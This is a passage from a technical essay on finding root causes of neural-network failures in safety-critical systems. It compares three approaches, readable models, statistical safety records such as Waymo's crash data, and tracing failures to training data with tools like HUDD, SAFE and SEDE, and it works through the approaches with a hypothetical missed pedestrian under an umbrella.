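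Being able to read the model did not reveal the correct value for asthma. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as harmless, but untreated asthma patients are at much higher risk, and data from hospitals that treat them all cannot show how much higher. Someone also has to recognise that a pattern is false. Most doctors would object to the asthma term, but they might miss a misleading curve for an obscure blood test. Lengerich and colleagues found that asthma still appeared to cut the odds of death by 20%, and that such effects did not depend on the type of model. A simple model is therefore just as likely as a complex one to learn a false pattern from the data, though people have a better chance of noticing it.

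That chance shrinks as the model grows. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by their effect on each patient and showed the top six. These six terms explain one patient's score reasonably well, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could go unnoticed.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's group has a mathematical argument for expecting readable models to keep up. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as all the models whose loss on the training data is within a small margin of the best:

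R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is the loss (a measure of error) of model f, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. If θ is 0.01 and the best model is wrong on 28% of cases, every model that is wrong on at most 29% is in the set.

The next step is to assume that every complicated model in F has a simple one within a distance δ. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, picture the Rashomon set as a region and pack it with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. By assumption, each ball contains at least one simple model, and every model in the region is accurate, so if 50 balls fit, there are at least 50 simple, accurate models. The argument does not guarantee any such model when the region is too small to fit even one ball.

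Noise enlarges the group of models that perform about equally well. For example, two borrowers may have identical credit histories, yet only one repays the loan. No model can tell them apart using those histories, so a complicated model gains little from its extra detail and may memorise chance patterns. When developers restrict themselves to simpler models to avoid this, a larger share of the remaining models falls in that group.

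The set is difficult to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Rudin's group, gives a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large. Rudin and colleagues tried this with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, boosted trees 72.3% and logistic regression 73.1%. A readable additive model with two layers did best, at 73.8%, and a single decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition in explaining black boxes, and the organisers had not expected a readable model to do as well as a black box.

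By the same argument, readable models should struggle when the set is small. Rudin and colleagues note that it can be tiny when a complicated function determines the answer without noise. Recognising pedestrians comes close to this, because a clear picture either contains a person or does not, and the relation between pixels and people is very complicated. The assumption about nearby simple models also looks doubtful here, since no known short list of rules about pixels behaves much like a good detector.

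### How much accuracy readable models lose on tables

For years, decision trees matched neural networks on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as patient records or sensor readings. People often cite this in support of Rudin's view. But the trees were mostly boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, so a person can read each small tree but not the combined model.

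*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, allows a more direct test because it includes the explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. In 2025, the best conventional neural network scored 1,569 and LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, scored 1,532. The explainable boosting machine scored 1,292.

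Since then, networks have pulled ahead of trees. A tabular foundation model is a network that its makers train in advance, often on artificial tables. A user gives it a table of known cases and a new case, and it predicts the missing value without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that one such network outperformed tuned boosted trees. Its successor in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), with 220 million weights, did so by a much wider margin. Prior Labs, which sells access to the TabPFN models, wrote the 2026 report, but a competitor's figures agree. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a model that came eleventh, gives these TabArena results from October 2026:

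| Method | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 33.8% |

Based on their Elo ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the explainable boosting machine about 97% of the time. But Elo reflects only which model wins, not by how much, so a model that always loses narrowly still gets a very low rating. The last column shows how much a user could cut a method's error, on average, by switching to the best method for each dataset. As a rough example, if a readable model missed ten worn pump bearings in every thousand, the best available method might miss eight. Engineers would have to weigh the two extra misses against the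 bearings they could save by reading the model, seeing why it missed the ten and correcting it.

Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. On FICO's data, the readable models lost no accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where many inputs matter only in combination. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably best at choosing categories. A firm would therefore have to try several methods before it could claim that no readable model was good enough.

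A benchmark result may also not carry over to a new place. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work at Prior Labs, tested 11 methods on 142 datasets, including cases where the model had to make predictions for a group it had never seen, such as a new hospital. Tabular foundation models did worse than boosted trees and conventional networks on such groups and on very large tables. By September, TabPFN-3.5 had caught up on unseen groups for tables of up to 100,000 rows. These results give little support to readable models, because the only one in the comparison was the linear model, which did poorly.

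Rudin objects to comparisons on fixed datasets altogether. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more when it could interpret the results, find errors in the data and try again. This is a good reason to build a readable model, but not always a reason to deploy it. A team could use an additive model to clean its data and then train a network on the result. It would get the network's accuracy but, like the pneumonia researchers, would be unable to tell what else the network had learned.

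Some researchers are trying to combine the advantages of readable models and neural networks. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which combinations of inputs to include in an additive model, which people can still read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) builds on a method that predicts by taking a weighted average of known cases. An investigator could see which past cases had the most weight, though not necessarily why the network rated them as similar.

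### Camera images

All these models need inputs that mean something by themselves, such as age or temperature. A pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, because the same pixel may show a coat in one frame and the road in the next. A curve relating that brightness to the chance of a pedestrian would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and no rule list or additive model working on raw pixels is nearly as accurate. Attempts to make readable models for images therefore keep a neural network and change its last steps.

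A *prototype network* compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it selects typical patches for each species, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it scores how closely parts of the image resemble each patch, then adds up the weighted scores to choose a species. The patches are part of the network's calculation, not a second model fitted afterwards. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from, but they are harder to train.

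For the man under the umbrella, a prototype network might show a weak match to every patch of a head and a fair match to a patch of legs. Investigators could then suspect that the hidden head was the cause and check whether any prototype included an umbrella. But the network still computes the resemblance with weights nobody can read. If it gave a low score to a head in plain view, investigators would know which comparison had failed but not why. Finding a pedestrian in a crowded street at night is also harder than naming the bird in a photograph.

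A *concept-bottleneck network* first scores concepts that people have chosen, such as "legs", "wheels" or "carrying something", and then makes its decision from those scores alone. If the second step is a short list of rules, anyone can read it. Investigators can also correct a concept's score by hand and see whether the decision changes, which directly tests whether that score caused the decision. However, the developers must label the concepts in the training images and include every important one. Training can push extra information into a concept's score, so that the number for "legs" partly reflects the background. When the network misses legs that are clearly visible, the cause lies in the step that scores the concepts, which nobody can read.

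Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions to their preference for readable models, such as when there is "no practical way" to create one. Together with Rudin's proposed rule, these exceptions would probably allow neural networks in a self-driving car's cameras but require a readable model for deciding when to brake, if one worked equally well. Investigators could then explain every braking decision from the cameras' output. But in the second version of the umbrella crash, the braking code was already readable and correct, and the detector failed.

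## The view that safety records matter more than explanations

No interpretable model could have replaced the detector that missed the man under the umbrella. But a regulator deciding whether to allow such detectors could ask how many pedestrians they miss, and whether human drivers miss more. Philosophers call this approach reliabilism. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats it as an alternative both to explaining opaque models and to replacing them with interpretable ones.

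### The case from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that patients got better. The best evidence of this kind comes from randomised trials, which can show that a treatment works without showing why.

Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher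 rates than those who weren't.

Supporters of the outcome-based view conclude that where people understand causes poorly, a tested result deserves more trust than an explanation. They would test a network on data from many places, compare it with current practice in a trial, and allow it only for the task it did well on.

Supporters of this view also argue that the models in the pneumonia study correctly predicted that asthma patients died less often under the usual care, and that the error would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care. They say that testing the models on that decision would have exposed the problem. But a trial could have exposed it only if asthma patients were sent home and more of them died, whereas doctors could spot the asthma term in a readable model before treating anyone.

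Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told Wired in 2018 that regulators should not insist on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people cannot explain how they do most things either, so regulators should judge the systems by their performance. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* defends this position but grants that interpretability is important.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explainability methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show that a network relied on the correct part of a chest X-ray, but not what it detected there. They recommend thorough validation instead and caution against requiring explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may even make wrong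 predictions harder to recognise.

This criticism applies less to root cause analysis. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit AI systems for flaws and biases, which is much like what investigators do after an accident. Investigators can test an explanation by changing the input and running the network again, which a doctor with a patient waiting usually cannot do. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that clinical validation alone cannot keep people in control of medical AI.

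### The cost of waiting for an explanation

If an opaque system is safer than what it would replace, keeping it out of use injures and kills people. Waymo estimated that, through the end of 2025, its cars had been in 544 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its estimate through June 2026 was 841, with the addition of Atlanta to the count accounting for at most 50 of the increase. If NHTSA had taken the cars off the road for those six months pending an explanation of their networks, and average drivers had covered the same miles, there would have been about 250 to 300 more injury crashes.

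In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), chief executive Jonathan Adkins complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that introducing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

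The argument depends on what the network would replace. On the road, the alternative is usually a human driver, who may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In an aircraft's flight controls, the alternative is often conventional software that almost never fails, so a network would need an extraordinary safety record to improve on it.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

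(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. A detector that recognises 3,000 pedestrians in a row might still miss one in every 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, they would need about 435 million miles. Showing in the same way that they are ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

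Aviation's target is much harder to test. Engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need 82 years, with no changes to the software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concluded that testing cannot support claims this strong. Their conclusion applies to ordinary software too, which is one reason aviation relies heavily on evidence about how engineers wrote the code.

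### The robotaxi record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers this distance too short for a meaningful comparison, but it does report more common outcomes, counting every crash regardless of fault. The 95% intervals below come from applying a standard method for rare events to Waymo's counts and treating the human rate as exact.

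| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo must report even trivial contact, while people often do not report their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day.

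The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It combined federal reports on automated vehicles with state police records and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The data ran from July 2021 to December 2024 and included nearly 50 million Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes, and the method used for the table gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

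San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own figures, with 90% fewer injury crashes, but the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The studies measure different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS called the cars safer "on a limited scale" and asked for better federal data.

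Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver far too low a standard. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

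There is less evidence about other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US autonomous vehicles had 5.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024. It calculated the total mileage from Waymo's market share, for which it had two estimates, 49% and 68%.

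### What a good record can miss

Waymo's record combines many software releases, and a new release can drive differently from the one before. The company pools them because each one has too few crashes to analyse separately. So far, the rate of injury crashes has not risen. It was about 0.71 per million miles up to the end of 2025, and Waymo's later figures imply about 0.61 for the next 100 million miles. The number of crashes with serious injuries stayed at three, although Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has the police report, so some recent ones may be missing.

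These figures also show how quickly a large fleet could test one release. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. By the rule of three, a release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. Waymo's cars drive about 550,000 miles a day and would cover that distance in less than four weeks. The same test for deaths would take 16 months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then. In either case, the public would be exposed to the new software before the test was complete.

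Conditions also change. Waymo's cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reported that analysts were concerned that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Supporters of the outcome-based view would limit the cars to the operational design domain where they built their safety record and extend it gradually, much as doctors may prescribe a drug only for the conditions in which trials have tested it. However, engineers who don't know what a network relies on may not recognise which changes matter. For example, a new style of raincoat could affect a pedestrian detector more than a move to another city.

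A good average can also hide a fault that recurs whenever the same situation does. Suppose a detector recognises 99.9% of pedestrians, and the 0.1% it misses are all people whose umbrellas hide their heads. On a wet evening it could miss several people in a row, and every car with the same software release would miss them too. Waymo's cars, for example, illegally passed stopped school buses while the company's injury statistics were far better than those of human drivers.

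Engineers can respond by keeping separate records for different situations, but each record then needs enough data of its own. To show that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 people with umbrellas, they would need about 3,000 encounters with such people and no misses. They would also have to think of keeping a record for umbrellas, and knowing an internal cause would help them do that.

A safety record is least useful for deciding what to repair. The researchers in the beta-carotene trial did not need to know why the supplements were harmful, because they could stop giving them. The operator of a network can likewise withdraw it or restrict its use. But if the operator wants to keep using the network, the crash count does not show whether to add training pictures, correct labels or replace a sensor.

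Showing that the repair worked takes time too. If a fault caused one crash every ten million miles, engineers would need 30 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that the repair had reduced the rate at all. They can get an answer sooner by replaying the original failure and simulating variations on it. But they need at least a hypothesis about the cause to choose useful variations.

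### How far probabilistic safety cases help

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses a safety case and other checks to judge, before release, whether a new version is safe enough. It does not treat its crash record as proof of this, but uses the record afterwards to see whether the judgement was sound.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a safety case that combines evidence about how developers made a network with its record in use. The quantity they want to limit is the probability that the network fails on a random demand, such as an image it has to classify:

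failure probability = sum over all inputs x of (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability that x occurs)

Assessors first decide how confident they are that the network's probability of failure is low, using evidence from data preparation, training and formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's behaviour over a range of inputs). They then update their confidence as the network operates without failing. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require them to assign a likelihood to every possible failure probability, and a careless choice could make the result too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial statement of belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

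For example, suppose the network must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, and assessors are 90% confident that it fails on no more than one in 100,000. In the worst case, if they are right, it fails exactly that often. If they are wrong, its failure rate is only just above the permitted limit, which makes the problem hardest to detect. After n demands without a failure, their confidence that the network meets the requirement is at least

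θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is 0.9, ε is 1/100,000 and p is 1/10,000. This reaches 95% after about 8,300 demands, whereas the rule of three requires 30,000. If the assessors had started with only 50% confidence, they would have needed almost 33,000. The method therefore saves testing only when the earlier evidence is strong, and people may disagree about whether a well-documented training process justifies 90% confidence.

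Even if engineers started out 90% confident that a system's failure rate was ten times better than aviation's target, they would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or some 95,000 years, to show that it meets the target.

The standard versions of the method also assume that neither the network nor the mix of situations it meets changes. Zhao and colleagues call changes in that mix a major challenge for all arguments based on field testing. They point to extensions for updated systems and new environments, but these are still research. The calculation also treats demands as independent, although a detector that misses a man in one video frame will probably miss him in the next. Zhao and colleagues expect this to matter little when failures are very rare, but want further studies.

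The method still has the problem of averages, because the failure probability is an average. If people whose heads are hidden make up one input in 100,000, a network that misses every one of them can still meet the requirement. Assessors could set a separate requirement for such people, but they would need separate evidence that the network meets it. After a failure, the method would lower assessors' confidence in the network, but engineers would still have to find out what to change.

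## The view that failures should be traced to data and development

After a network fails, engineers can look for something to change by asking which inputs it gets wrong, what its training data lacked, and which development step failed to catch the problem. Supporters of this view hold that the answers are an adequate root cause, even if nobody learns what the network computed internally.

### Why the cause may lie outside the network

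The practical argument is that engineers usually repair a network by adding pictures, correcting labels or rewriting a requirement and then retraining it, and rarely by editing individual weights. Tracing a failure to the data or requirements therefore already points to a repair. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA took the position that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

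*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) defines a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. In the paper's example, a network labels most female doctors as nurses. Engineers might notice that the misclassified doctors tend to have long hair, discover that the training set contains few female doctors, and add more. This definition is looser than NASA's because removing the cause only has to make the defect less common.

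According to Fahmy and colleagues, the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 require firms to identify situations where a system might be unsafe and to design countermeasures. A firm can do both without examining the network's internal workings. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that checks who is in each car seat and misclassifies child seats with a bag in them. Engineers could add pictures of such seats to the training data and, if that did not work, install a radar.

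### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance gives investigators records to search. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight control software company, developed the process in two joint projects, which Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds steps for data and training, which turn the V into a W. The last column of the table below applies each step to the man under the umbrella.

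| Step | What engineers do | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | State what the system must do, and where | They leave out rain |
| Data management | Collect and label data for training, validation and testing | Labellers skip people whose heads are hidden |
| Learning process management | Choose the measures of success, candidate designs and training set-up | The measure gives rare cases almost no weight |
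| Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation data | Training stops too early |
| Learning process verification | Evaluate the chosen model on the test data and study its failures | The test data has no umbrellas either |
| Model implementation | Convert the model to run on the vehicle's hardware | Compression lowers some scores |
| Inference model verification | Check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use | Engineers repeat only the speed tests |
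| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data matches the requirements and that the team used it correctly | Reviewers count rainy scenes but not what they show |
| Requirements verification | Check the system against its requirements | Track tests use only bareheaded dummies |

If the developers kept exact versions of the data, labels, training settings and model, investigators could trace the failure to a decision that somebody could make differently next time. They could first run the model as it was before conversion. If it gives the man 0.8 instead of 0.3, the conversion caused the error. If it also gives him 0.3, they can search the training pictures for umbrellas. If they find plenty, they check the labels. If they find none, they check what the collectors were required to photograph.

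Such a search will nearly always find something, because no dataset contains everything. A dataset that lacks people with umbrellas probably also lacks people carrying ladders, yet the network may still detect them well. A gap in the data is a cause only if filling it would have prevented the miss, and investigators cannot establish that from development records alone.

Alongside EASA's rulemaking, industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists supporting information for the standard as a draft due in June 2027.

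### How software groups failures

Fahmy and colleagues worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. One of its networks estimates where a driver is looking. It was right on about 96% of 132,630 test images, but the simulator that produced them had drawn few heads turned fully to one side, so the average could hide a failure that occurs whenever the driver turns. Finding such a pattern by hand would mean looking through 5,371 failing images. Their software, HUDD, reduces this work in six steps:

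1. It collects the test images that the network gets wrong.
2. For each image, it calculates how much every unit contributed to the output. The result for one layer is a heatmap.
3. It compares the heatmaps and groups images for which similar units mattered.
4. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and names what they have in common.
5. The software searches a pool of new, unlabelled images for those closest to each group, and engineers label only these.
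6. It duplicates images from small groups until all groups are the same size, adds them to the original training data and retrains the network from its existing weights.

The second step works backwards from the output. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = sum over k of Rₖ × zᵢₖ / (sum over j of zⱼₖ)

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the later layer, and zᵢₖ is the contribution unit k received from unit i in the earlier layer. In simple layers, this contribution is unit i's activation times the connecting weight, counting only positive weights. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 3 and 1, the units that sent them get relevances of 0.45 and 0.15. HUDD uses these numbers only to sort images, so the engineer doesn't have to interpret them.

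HUDD produced 16 groups for the gaze network. An engineer who looked at five images per group would see 80 images, or 1.5% of the failures. Across six networks, the number of groups ranged from 14 to 71.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, replaced the heatmaps so that firms could analyse networks they had bought and whose internals they could not inspect. Their software, SAFE, runs each failing image through a second network that others have trained on a large general collection of photographs. That network turns the image into a list of visual features, which SAFE compresses to 256 numbers. SAFE then looks for dense clusters of similar images. Extracting the features took at most three and a half minutes, while HUDD needed up to 65 minutes for its heatmaps.

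### Whether the groups match real causes

Fahmy and colleagues reported that HUDD found all the distinct causes of error, but a later comparison with SAFE was less favourable. For three networks, the researchers listed conditions in which they expected errors, such as a gaze on the border between two directions. HUDD's groups covered 71%, 50% and 60% of these conditions, and SAFE's covered 92%, 64% and 80%.

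These lists were still the researchers' guesses about what made the networks fail. In their 2023 study, Attaoui and colleagues created failures with known causes by altering images that a network handled correctly until it failed. For example, they drew a mask or sunglasses on a driver, blurred or darkened the picture, or placed a washing machine on the back seat. They used nine such alterations on six networks, including a steering system and a detector of other cars, and compared 99 combinations of methods for describing and grouping the images.

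Attaoui and colleagues measured *purity*, the share of a group's images that have its most common planted cause, and *coverage*, the share of planted causes that make up at least 90% of some group. The combination they recommend, which like SAFE uses features from a general-purpose network, averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. Methods based on the failing network's own heatmaps generally did worse. They suggest this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered, whereas blur or darkness affects the whole image. But a heatmap method produced the purest groups on failures that the networks already had.

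The recommended method made 174 groups for 28 causes, so an engineer would see most causes several times. This takes some extra time but does little other harm. A larger limitation is that all the planted causes are visible to people. If a network failed because of a faint pattern left by a camera's image compression, the groups might look like random collections of pictures.

Someone must also name the cause correctly. In a test of SAFE, 19 doctoral students looked at images from its groups and chose from a list what the images had in common. Engineers in a real investigation would not have such a list. The students' answers were right 89% of the time with five images and 74% with 15, although the study was too small to establish that more images made the task harder.

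### Turning a shared feature into a tested rule

A feature that failing images share may not have caused the failure. People under umbrellas usually appear on wet streets in poor light, so a group of missed pedestrians with umbrellas would share all three features. To find out which features matter, engineers can change one at a time, for example by rendering the same man on the same street with and without his umbrella.

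*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that does something similar automatically. SEDE starts with a group of real images that a network got wrong and searches for simulator settings that produce similar images. The search keeps the best settings, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. SEDE then looks for similar images that the network gets wrong and others that it gets right. A rule-learning program compares the two sets and produces conditions that separate them. For example, the network might fail when the driver's head turns by more than 60 degrees and the angle of the light exceeds 45 degrees.

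Fahmy and colleagues tested each group's rules on 500 new simulated images that met their conditions. A network that classifies head position was right on 87% of random simulated images but on only 6% to 80% of those that fitted a rule. Across three networks, accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 groups tested. This largely answers the objection about coincidence, because the researchers chose the conditions before observing the failures. But a rule under which the network is still right 80% of the time leaves much of the failure unexplained.

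SEDE also depends on what its simulator can render. The researchers had to leave out five of the original 31 groups, one of them possibly because the drivers wore jewellery, which the simulator could not render. The three searches took about 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 with a more realistic one.

Even a well-tested rule only describes when a network fails, not why, and the reason may not be missing data. A detector trained on thousands of examples of people under umbrellas could still miss them, perhaps because its camera's resolution is too low. The rule also would not predict related failures, such as missing people who carry boxes on their heads, while knowing the internal cause might make them predictable.

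### Which training examples contributed

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes, but nobody can do that for millions of pictures. The *influence function* estimates the result without retraining:

change in loss on the failing image if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

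Here z is a training example and n is the number of training examples. The gradient g_z is the rate at which the loss on z changes with each weight, and g_test is the same gradient for the failing image. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹g_z divided by n approximates how the weights would shift if z were left out of training, and multiplying that shift by g_test estimates the change in loss on the failing image.

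Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training examples, and that g_test is 0.6, g_z is −0.4 and H is 2. The estimated change in the error on the failing image from removing z is 0.6 × (−0.4) / 2 / 1,000, or −0.00012. Removing z would slightly reduce the error, so z helped cause the failure. If the highest-ranked examples showed people under umbrellas labelled as background, investigators would have a good candidate for a data cause.

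The method can only rank examples that are in the dataset. If the developers never collected pictures of people under umbrellas, the ranking might instead show café parasols with the label "background". That would be a useful clue, but an investigator would still have to work out what was missing.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that removing an example moves the weights only a little. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression, whose loss has a simple bowl shape. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and training often stops before reaching the bottom of one. For a network with 100 million weights, H would have ten million billion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. Estimates for single examples can also mislead. If the dataset contains 100 nearly identical mislabelled pictures, removing one may change little because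 the other 99 remain, but removing all of them could prevent the failure.

Investigators should treat a high-ranking example as a possible cause of the failure. They can test this by retraining the network several times with and without the whole group of high-ranking examples. Several runs are necessary because random choices in training can also change the score.

### Retraining as a corrective action

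Retraining is the usual repair under this view, and it also tests the diagnosis. Attaoui and colleagues compared retraining on images chosen by SAFE with retraining on images chosen by HUDD or at random. The table shows average accuracy over ten repetitions.

| Network's task | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
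| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Wearing glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

SAFE did best on all six tasks, but on five of them most of the improvement came from retraining on more images of any kind. For facial landmarks, random images accounted for 29 of the 34 percentage points gained. Knowing which images failed added between half a point and about five points. A rise in accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't show that a firm has found the cause of the failures, because the network may only have needed more data.

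The comparison may also make HUDD and SAFE look better than they are, because both used failures in the test set to choose new images, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of test data can invalidate claims about how a network will perform on new data. Testing on separate images that were not used to choose the repair would give a fairer result.

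The gaze network was the most accurate before retraining and so the closest to one a firm might install. SAFE's improvement would reduce the network's errors on its test set from about 5,400 to about 4,300. *HUDD* (2022), a paper on the software tool, presents such retraining as a way for engineers to show that they took measures to improve safety. Retraining may satisfy a standard that requires a reduction in unsafe situations, but it falls well short of the nuclear requirement to "preclude repetition".

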